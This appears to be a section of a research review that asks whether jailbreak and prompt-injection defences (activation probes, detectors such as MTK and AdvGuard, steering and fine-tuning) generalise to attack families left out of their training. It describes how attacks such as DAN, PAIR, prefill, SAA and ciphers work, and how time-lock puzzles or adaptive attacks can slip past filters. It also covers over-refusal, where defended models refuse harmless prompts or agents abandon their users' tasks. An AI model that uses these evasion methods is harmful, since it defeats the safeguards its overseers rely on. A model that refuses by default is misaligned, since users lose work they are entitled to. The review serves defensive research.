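The studies that seem to disagree used different comparisons and asked different questions of them.

| Study | Activations compared | Test on other attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | The same request with and without a jailbreak | Subtract the direction | Most jailbreaks fail |
| Yu and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Restore the feature, or train without it | All four attacks weaken |
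| Wei and colleagues | Successful and refused harmful inputs | Remove movement along the direction | Other image attacks weaken |
| Kirch and colleagues | Successful and failed jailbreaks | Predict success | Often worse than guessing |

Yu and colleagues call the difference between harmful and harmless requests a refusal feature, while Ball and colleagues call it harmfulness. Because models normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, comparing the two kinds of request cannot show whether the difference reflects refusal or harmfulness.

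*HARC* (2026) measures harmfulness and refusal along separate directions and finds that jailbreaks affect them differently. DAN, a persona jailbreak, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal active. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but activated refusal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found a pattern like DAN's in the prefill attack, where the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Refusals fell to chance level, but a probe still classified the requests as harmful, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Restoring the model's own refusal state brought refusals back to 74%.

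Most likely, attacks interfere with different steps on the way to a refusal, and many can be reversed by intervening near the end. This would explain why pushing a model back towards refusal works against many families, even though a probe trained on some of them cannot predict success for another. It also means that a detector of harmfulness could catch DAN and prefill attacks but miss PAIR. A developer who strengthens refusal itself therefore has more reason to expect results on known families to carry over to new ones than a developer who trains a detector on how the known families look. The evidence is limited to fairly small models, with at most 19 billion parameters in the four studies in the table.

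### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers in image recognition faced the same question earlier. Attackers in that field change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and most defences were designed only for small changes to pixel values. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that included four new kinds of attack, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks missing from their training.

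Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out when protection should carry over. Let S be the set of changes the developer trained against and T a larger set that includes S. The classifier f first turns an image into features h, then assigns a label from them. The variation V(h, T) is the greatest distance an attacker can move the features using changes in T, averaged over images. The theorem is

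L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where L is the expected loss under the worst allowed change. The numbers ρ and σ limit how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output and how fast that output can change with the features. If an attacker can barely move the features, the output and the loss can barely change either.

The theorem assumes that ρ and σ are finite, but the harder condition is that V(h, T) must be small, which the developer cannot check because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some fixed function of the variation under known attacks gives an upper bound on the variation under new ones. They prove that such a function exists for linear features and certain limits on pixel changes, but leave the question open for neural networks. Without restrictions on the features, no such function exists if the developer has prepared only for unaltered images,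 because the variation on S is then zero however large it is on T.

In their experiments, how well a defence carried over depended heavily on the new attack. One classifier trained against small pixel changes labelled 66.7% of images correctly under those changes. Accuracy was still 66.5% when the attacker could also alter colours, but fell to 0.8% when the attacker could instead warp the image slightly. Training the classifier to keep its features stable under the known changes raised accuracy on warped images to 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three percentage points.

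Under the shared-mechanism hypothesis, stability against known jailbreaks similarly limits what new ones can do. This assumption is harder to state precisely for language because there is no obvious limit on how far an attacker can rewrite a request.

### Formal limits on alignment and filtering

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions a jailbreak always exists. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which has weight α. They assume that α is above zero, that the bad component behaves badly after any prompt, and that each further sentence typical of it distinguishes it from the good component by at least β on average. A prompt can then make the model behave almost as badly as the bad component, to within a margin ε, if its length in sentences is

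(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Each sentence typical of the bad component is evidence that the text comes from it, so the model gives that component more weight when continuing the text. For example, if α is about two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

Those values fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, but they had to use specially fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the components, and they studied traits such as agreeableness rather than requests for dangerous information. The theorem also doesn't establish whether attackers will find the prompt, so a low success rate on a list could still usefully predict how well they will do.

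Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computation to open. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. The filter cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

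The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use. It also requires a model designed to solve the puzzles, and the researchers concede that this may be contrived. They prove a similar result for output filters, including ones that run longer than the model, but in that proof they also construct the standard of harm, and the filter cannot consult it.

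Defences that read activations fall outside these theorems. For an ordinary prompt filter, the realistic danger is an encoding that the main model can decode but the smaller filter cannot. Testing the filter on known encodings would not rule this out. Replacing the main model with a more capable one could also create this problem, even if the filter and its test score stayed the same.

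## Detectors tested on attack types left out of training

A jailbreak detector labels prompts malicious or benign. Developers often test one by pooling several collections of prompts, training on most of the pool and testing on the rest. The test prompts are new to the detector, but they come from the same collections as the training prompts. A stricter test leaves a whole collection, or a whole kind of attack, out of training and uses it for testing. Simple detectors take minutes to retrain, so researchers can repeat the stricter test for every collection.

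### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Only some of the malicious prompts are jailbreaks. The others are plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails, code and the output of software tools.

The main detector was a linear probe. It takes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of a prompt, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Leave-one-dataset-out testing then works as follows:

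1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, then evaluate all the scores together.

Fomin summarised the scores by AUC (also written AUROC), the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the mixed pool into five parts and tests on each in turn, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The probe ranked the benign prompt above the malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the first test and 88 in the second.

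Across four models from three families, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on left-out datasets than in cross-validation. All four had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not show which would lose the most. Part of the gap may come from pooling scores, because a different probe scores each left-out dataset and a general shift in scores between probes would lower the pooled AUC.

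The results for single datasets do not have that problem. The table shows the share of prompts in each dataset that the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified correctly without having trained on that dataset.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Prompt injections in tool output | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks, with some harmless prompts | 78.6% |
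| BIPIA | Mostly prompt injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet their results are 48 points apart. The results also don't carry over between models. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent prompts. Small design choices also affect accuracy. When Fomin read Llama's activations four tokens later, accuracy on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%, but accuracy on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails, fell from 71% to 29%.

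### Whether detectors learn to recognise datasets

Fomin suggests this happens because detectors partly learn which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the correct label. For example, the Enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails. A probe that learned to treat email formatting as harmless would do well on other Enron emails but badly on malicious emails.

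The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, with each number meant to stand for one concept. Datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely benign cannot explain the whole gap, because detection accuracy on five datasets that mix the two kinds of prompt was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was missing from training.

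To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared their weights with and without it. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.03. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. That share ranged from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

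If shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, training the probe to ignore the source of a prompt, and erasing the directions in activation space that best identified the datasets. The remedies changed accuracy by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. Erasing the directions lowered overall accuracy the most, though the effect varied by dataset, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Erasing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. Some of the directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to help identify attacks too, which would explain why the remedies failed.

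The drop on unfamiliar datasets is well established across these models, but that shortcuts cause it is only a plausible hypothesis, and Fomin does not claim more. Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them.

### Leaving out a whole category of attack

A new dataset may contain only familiar kinds of attack, so Fomin also compared training without one dataset to training without any dataset in its category, in an appendix. The table gives accuracy on the prompts left out of training.

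| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Leaving out single datasets lowered the pooled AUC by 8.4 points, and leaving out whole categories lowered it by a further 2.8 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the dataset being unfamiliar. Plain harmful requests were the exception, because AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations. Training a probe on one somewhat improves its performance on the other, and this benefit disappears when both are left out.

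The second row does not establish that a detector loses only one point on an unseen jailbreak family. The category contained just two datasets, one of role-play and similar tricks and the other of multilingual jailbreaks, and these may have been too different for training on one to help much in detecting the other. Two of the datasets that Fomin classed as "mixed" also contain jailbreaks, and these apparently stayed in the training data. The comparison also treats all jailbreaks as one category, so it does not measure how well a detector trained on role-play would detect encoding. Kirch and colleagues did leave out single jailbreak methods and got much worse results, but their probes predicted which jailbreaks would succeed, which is a different task.

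In the appendix, accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out of training. Training on related attacks had made the probe worse at detecting the LLMail attacks, contrary to the usual advice to collect more examples.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Its operator decides what false alarm rate users will tolerate, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that 5% of a sample of benign prompts score above it. The detector's usefulness then depends on the share of attacks that score above that threshold.

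A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attack at the threshold its operator chooses. Suppose every attack scores higher than 920 of 1,000 benign prompts and lower than the other 80, which gives an AUC of 0.92. If the operator allows only 50 false alarms, the threshold has to be above all the attacks' scores, so the detector misses them all. It would catch all of them if the operator allowed slightly more than 80 false alarms.

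Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found cases very close to this one. They tested four detectors that use a model's activations or gradients, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve jailbreak families. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one of these detectors, MTK, without any jailbreak samples, and describe it in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK keeps a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 plainly harmful prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks the bank by closeness to the new prompt and records how high the nearest benign prompts rank. It flags the new prompt if these ranks look unusual across the layers for a benign prompt.

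Zhang and colleagues reported a mean AUC of 0.94 for MTK across ten attacks on Llama-2-7B. The attacks were new to the detector, but the requests inside them came from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the harmful prompts in MTK's bank. This overlap probably doesn't explain much of the result, since a version of MTK with harmful prompts from another source scored about as well in their tests.

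The choice of benign prompts made a larger difference. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, MTK raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2.

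MTK hardly detected some of the attack families included in that average. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of prompts from SAA, an attack that adds an optimised string to a fixed template, despite an AUC of 0.918. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

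Tehabsim and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the prompts in MTK's bank, so all twelve jailbreak families were unseen for the probe too. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, it caught between 40.3% and 70.5% of attacks on average, depending on the model. At about 1%, it caught between 18.8% and 41.6%, and none of the other three detectors exceeded 41.6% on any model. Even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms on a service with millions of ordinary users. The detectors generalized to new families, but much less than you would expect from their AUCs.

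### Gaining one family and losing others

A developer who finds that a detector misses SAA might add similar prompts to its reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful prompts with prompts shaped like SAA, kept separate from the SAA prompts in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they refitted the detector and reset its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows detection rates averaged over three versions of the bank.

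| Model | SAA, control | SAA, with similar prompts | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven, with similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the detector began to catch all SAA attacks but lost between six and seven points on the other families. On Llama-2 it began to catch SAA attacks with no loss on the other families, and on Mistral it got worse on every family. The losses probably occurred because all families share one threshold. Changing the reference bank also changes the scores of benign prompts, and if these rise, the threshold has to rise with them. Attacks whose scores have not risen as much then fall below it.

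An average over the families can hide such losses. On Llama-3, the mean over the twelve families rose from 72.3% to 75.0% when the bank included SAA-like prompts, even though the detector got worse at catching attacks from the other eleven.

The experiment covers one detector and one added family, so it does not establish how common such losses are. MTK may be unusually sensitive to its reference bank. On Mistral, its detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% when only the random draw of the bank changed. Zhang and colleagues' released settings were also favourable. Among at least 50 random seeds, the one they chose for each model ranked first by mean AUC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why those seeds were chosen, but they recommend reporting results over many draws.

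### How different the left-out attacks were

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving an attack family out of training made almost no difference. The attacks were attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions, which are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking. The researchers left out each of four families in turn and caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms.

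Their detector, AdvGuard, links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one. Its final classifier uses only the strength and pattern of these links, not the words. The four attacks produce their queries by paraphrasing, optimisation, random mutation and a trained attacking agent, but all of them repeatedly try new versions of a request for the same hidden text, so they may look much alike to the classifier. The benign prompts for training and testing also came from one pool. In the main experiments, where attacks were mixed into ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of them. Oddly, it scored higher on unseen families than in several of these ordinary tests, most likely because leaving out a family made for an easy test.

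In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks, leaving each of five types out of the training data in turn. The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 every time. However, three of the five types belong to one larger group, in which the attacker claims a special mode or a more powerful model, so when one was left out, the other two were still in the training data. The detector missed between 0% and 4% of these three types, and 8% of ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the most distinct type. They conclude that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy is, the less likely the detector is to catch it.

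Even the 8% may be too low. Hawkins and colleagues labelled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of the omitted type probably remained in the training data. They also left out types but not whole datasets, so a detector could recognise a new type from the same collections just by learning the most common words in their jailbreaks, which include "chatgpt", "openai" and "dan".

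*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average AUCs between 0.968 and 0.982 for a detector that uses no attack-specific data. In that test, too, the safe inputs came from a different dataset than the attacks, so differences between the datasets may explain some of the detector's success.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a harder version of such tests for detectors of attacks on AI agents. It leaves each of seven attack families out of training in turn, along with the benign sessions from the same host computers, so a detector cannot pass by having learned what ordinary activity on those computers looks like.

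Test data can also differ too much from what a detector was built to catch. According to *GuardNet* (2026), a released detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 plain harmful and harmless requests. *GuardNet* attributes the gap to memorisation. But protectai-v2 was built to find prompt injections, and when Fomin tested it, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. It may have scored zero because JBB-Behaviors contained nothing it was designed to catch.

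A similar doubt applies to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which compared ten released detectors on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some detectors had been trained on the public prompts. However, many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which may be harder to recognise. Separating the two explanations would require public prompts that are equally subtle. The contrast between the two detectors is still a reason not to choose one by its score on public data.

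### Attackers who do not respond to the detector

The tests above on left-out datasets and families are all static. Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a detector performs on different data, not how well it resists someone trying to evade it. Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector.

Such tests can therefore reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out. If a detector misses 57% of the prompts in HarmBench, whose writers had never seen the detector, an attacker can get past it without special effort. A detector that catches 99% of a left-out family may still fail against an adaptive attack, as other published defences have. Fomin's probe classified 81.8% of all prompts correctly when their datasets were left out of training, but an attacker who discovered its weakness on HarmBench would have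 no reason to use other kinds of prompts.

Repeated attempts make a miss more likely. A detector that catches 90% of attempts will miss at least one out of ten about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. One person's attempts are not independent, but someone who learns from each failure should get through more often than that.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the stream of attacks instead of relying on each separate decision. Their method raises an alarm when recent attack prompts no longer resemble any known source. They prove that the chance of missing a new source falls exponentially as the method considers more recent prompts. A small number of prompts is enough only if the new source is clearly different from all the known ones. An attacker who knew about the method could try to make new jailbreaks resemble old ones.

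## Models trained or steered against some attacks and tested on others

Unlike detectors, some defences change how the model itself responds, either through further training or through steering, which adjusts the model's activations while it runs. Researchers can also test these defences on attacks that were not used to develop them.

When such a defence stops attacks from a held-out family, there are three likely reasons. The model may have generalised, becoming better at recognising harmful requests in any form. The held-out family may closely resemble the training attacks. Or the model may now refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. Only the first would give a developer much reason to expect protection against a jailbreak unlike any in the training data.

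Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example in *HarmBench*, a model called R2D2 that they trained to refuse prompts produced by GCG, the attack that adds a calculated string of characters. They report that the training gave record resistance to GCG and greatly improved resistance to a wide range of other attacks. However, in their comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, no defence worked well against every attack. Attackers who adapted their prompts to R2D2 later broke it completely.

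HarmBench splits its data by harmful request rather than by attack family. Developers may tune a defence on 100 of its 510 requests and must keep the other 410 for testing.

### New versions of known attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how well a developer could block a jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. Their most effective method trains the filter that screens prompts, rather than the model behind it:

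1. Collect one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies.
2. Have a language model write variations on it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Fine-tune the filter on these variations and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it refuses no more of its training prompts than before.

Averaged over three chat models, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attempts with the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies. These cuts leave about 1/250 and 1/16 of the original rate, which is consistent with the paper's claims of reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15.

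Peng and colleagues call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but each is a variant of a strategy that the filter had already learned from.

| Strategy | What the filter learned from | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request | Adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits in an unfinished table or program | The request sits in an unfinished paragraph |
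| Skeleton Key | The attacker asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | The prompt is full of examples of compliance | More examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation approaches the request gradually | The same, in encoded text |
| Cipher | A Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |

Some of the alterations come from other strategies on the list. ReNeLLM also uses misspellings and translated words, and encoding a Crescendo conversation combines Crescendo with the idea behind Cipher. The researchers never left out a whole strategy, so the 93.6% is not evidence about a seventh strategy.

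With one example per strategy, both the fine-tuned filter and a set of text-matching patterns cut the success of known versions more than 15-fold, but the patterns lost much more of their effectiveness on the altered versions. Training the filter on more varied examples within a family also helped. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across the known and altered versions together when the filter trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, compared with about 1.3% when it trained with 1,000 attempted variations per strategy.

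The filter's refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues measured them on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that was also their source of harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that this overlap probably explains part of the result, and refusals might rise more on harmless prompts from other sources.

### How closely the held-out families resemble the training families

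*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering defence that can be trained on as few as 30 prompts. It picks 20% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and learns to turn each head's output up or down depending on the prompt, without changing the model's own weights.

In the main experiment, the 15 harmful training prompts were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG prompts. The researchers then tested five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on nine types of harmful prompt. The defended models rejected 96.58% of these prompts on average, compared with 71.2% for the same models without the defence.

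Six of the nine types were absent from training, but five of those six closely resemble GCG. UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA, PEZ and GCG-M all search for an effective string using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the text would affect the answer. GCG-M is a version of GCG that works on several requests and models at once. Only PAIR, which produces ordinary prose, is a clearly different kind of attack. All six date from 2019 to 2023.

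Some of these attacks hardly worked even without a defence. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B rejected 97.45% of UAT prompts and 95.32% of PEZ prompts, compared with 94.47% of plain harmful requests, so stopping these attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. PAIR is more informative because it often succeeded. On OpenChat-3.5, the defence raised the rejection rate for PAIR from 30.21% to 82.13%, a large improvement on a held-out family, but the rates for the five relatives of GCG were higher, between 90.64% and 97.45%.

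Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, tried to prepare models for new families of jailbreaks by training them on the basic operations that attacks use. They broke 13 jailbreak methods down into 21 such operations, including replacing words, translating, reversing text and placing the request in a fictional scene. They first trained models to reason about which operations a prompt uses to hide its purpose. Then they used reinforcement learning, with extra reward for exploring operations that were not on the list. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old operations, a model trained this way should recognise them.

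On Qwen2.5-7B, four attacks that the researchers class as unseen succeeded on 88% to 94% of requests from one benchmark before training and 2% to 6% after it. The first stage of training alone cut the success rates of two attacks built from known operations, ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, to 3.21% and 4.56%, but the rates for the four unseen attacks were still between 12.87% and 32.73%. A developer who stopped after that stage and tested only the known attacks would have badly underestimated how often the unseen ones succeeded.

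The label "unseen" is doubtful for at least one of the four attacks. FlipAttack works by reversing text, and reversal is one of the 21 operations. Yet FlipAttack remained the most successful of the four on every model. All these success rates may be low because the judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and Pu and colleagues counted only a 5 as a success. An answer with some prohibited content could score 4 and count as a failed attack.

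Pu and colleagues' most useful result for predicting transfer comes from varying which attack methods supplied the operations. They trained a model using operations from two or three methods, chosen at random from a pool of five, and tested it on the methods left out. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against the missing methods, while operations from PAIR and FlipAttack protected less, even though both training sets covered two of the five methods. Pu and colleagues suggest that ReNeLLM and CodeAttack share deeper similarities with one of the held-out attacks, which hides a request in the parameters of a software function. If so, much of the transfer came from similarity between attack families.

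### Whether wider coverage helps

Obidov and colleagues also trained versions of their defence on one kind of harmful prompt at a time, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts for each version. The last column gives refusals of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

| Harmful training prompts | Harmful test prompts rejected | Harmless prompts refused |
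|---|---|---|
| 15 plain requests | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| 15 GCG prompts | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| 5 of each | 96.58% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, did almost exactly as well as training on all three kinds. Plain requests are also one of the nine test types, but leaving them out lowers the average only from 96.44% to 96.1%.

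Training on more varied prompts sometimes coincided with worse protection. On DeepSeek-7B, the defence rejected 93.19% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but only 72.77% after the mixed training, which included five human-written jailbreaks. On OpenChat-3.5, the rate was 85.11% after plain training and 74.04% after mixed training. Both training sets had 15 harmful prompts, so adding attack families left fewer examples of each. With 60 harmful prompts in the mixed set, the defence rejected 98.72% of human-written jailbreaks on DeepSeek-7B and 94.47% on OpenChat-3.5.

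These results fit the shared-mechanism hypothesis. But covering more kinds of attack would show little benefit on a test dominated by relatives of GCG, even if it helped against other attacks. None of the nine attack types is devoted to ciphers, translation or multi-turn conversations, where a defence trained on plain English requests seems most likely to fail.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that also needs no jailbreak prompts. It starts from the activations for harmful requests that a model refuses, and searches for directions that lead away from refusal. The resulting activations simulate successful jailbreaks. The defence then learns to push them back towards refusal while leaving the activations for harmless requests unchanged. These two steps repeat. Across three models and six established jailbreak families, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. Refusal-feature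 training is similar, but it removes one known feature, whereas this method keeps searching for new directions.

Real jailbreaks occupy part of the model's activation space, and the researchers also measured how much of that part their simulated jailbreaks covered. The share grew during training as the defence became more robust. This coverage may be more relevant than the number of jailbreak families, but measuring it requires real jailbreaks for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the space future jailbreaks will occupy.

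The most direct argument for covering a wider range of attacks comes from work on prompt injection, and it may not carry over to jailbreaks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against Qwen3-4B, then added its successful injections to a defender's training data. The attacking model had converged on two templates. After the defender was trained, the attacks in its training data succeeded less often, but the success rate of one held-out family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of strategies in the training data.

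The narrow training helped overall, though it made the model more vulnerable to one family of attacks. The average attack success rate over five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The success rate of an adaptive attack that repeatedly mutated its injections fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

To widen coverage, He and colleagues gave the attacker extra reward for strategies that differed from its earlier attacks. They divided the attacker's training into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested the defenders against ChatInject, a held-out attack family. Without the extra reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% against the first phase's defender to 25% against the last phase's. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends suggest that training on more varied attacks helps, but the run with the reward only got down to the rate at which the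 other started, and the final rates were only five points apart.

A second comparison shows a larger effect. A defender trained only on fixed attacks let through 26.0% of held-out fixed attacks and 50.0% of mutation-based ones. When the training data came from the attacker that sought variety, the rates were 4.19% and 17.5%. But the injections in that data had all succeeded against the original model, so the improvement may come partly from their strength rather than their variety. There may also be a reporting error, because another table in the paper gives the same 4.19% for a variant that is described differently. Wider coverage probably helped, but neither comparison shows by how much.

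### Refusing more of everything

A model that refuses every request would pass any held-out test of jailbreaks, so researchers also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts, especially ones that resemble harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates for such prompts before and after each defence. The first two rows are averages over five models, and the last two rows use a different set of prompts.

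| Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionSwitch, 30 training prompts | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts | 8.6% | 81.6% |
| Basic operations, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.89% | 6.89% |
| Basic operations, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.14% | 8.15% |

Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts, less than half a percentage point behind AttentionSwitch, so the two methods would have scored almost equally on a test that used only attacks. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of everyday harmless instructions, compared with 97.68% for AttentionSwitch.

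The fine-tuning had ruined four of the five models, which each scored about 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. The fifth and largest model, Gemma-3, still answered 96.40% of everyday instructions and rejected 98.96% of harmful prompts, but it also refused 18.40% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, up from 2.80%.

A general increase in refusals can explain little of AttentionSwitch's own result. The share of harmful prompts that got past the models fell from 28.8% to 3.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. Such an increase cannot explain the results for the models that Pu and colleagues trained on basic operations, because those models refused fewer harmless prompts than before. Their scores on a general test of helpfulness fell by about one percentage point.

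An agent under prompt injection can fail in a similar way, by abandoning its user's task and so avoiding being hijacked. He and colleagues therefore counted completed tasks. Their final defence, RETA, trains the model to check each action against the user's request. On Qwen3-4B without any attack, RETA completed 60.8% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended model. The researchers found cases in which the trained model treated necessary data as unsafe and gave up on the task.

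### Held-out scores and adaptive attacks

Even a defence that generalizes to a new attack family may not hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. Obidov and colleagues took the version of AttentionSwitch trained only on plain requests, which had seen neither GCG nor PAIR, and ran each attack directly against the defended models. GCG's average success rate rose from 4.4% with fixed prompts to 11.1%, and PAIR's rose from 6.2% to 18.5%. The attack families were the same in both tests, so the increase came from the attacker's access to the defence.

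The defences' ranking carried over to adaptive attacks better than their rejection rates did. AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of adaptive attempts on average, compared with 79.5% and 65.7% for two other steering defences. The three had ranked in the same order in the main test, which used fixed prompts, after training on the mixed set.

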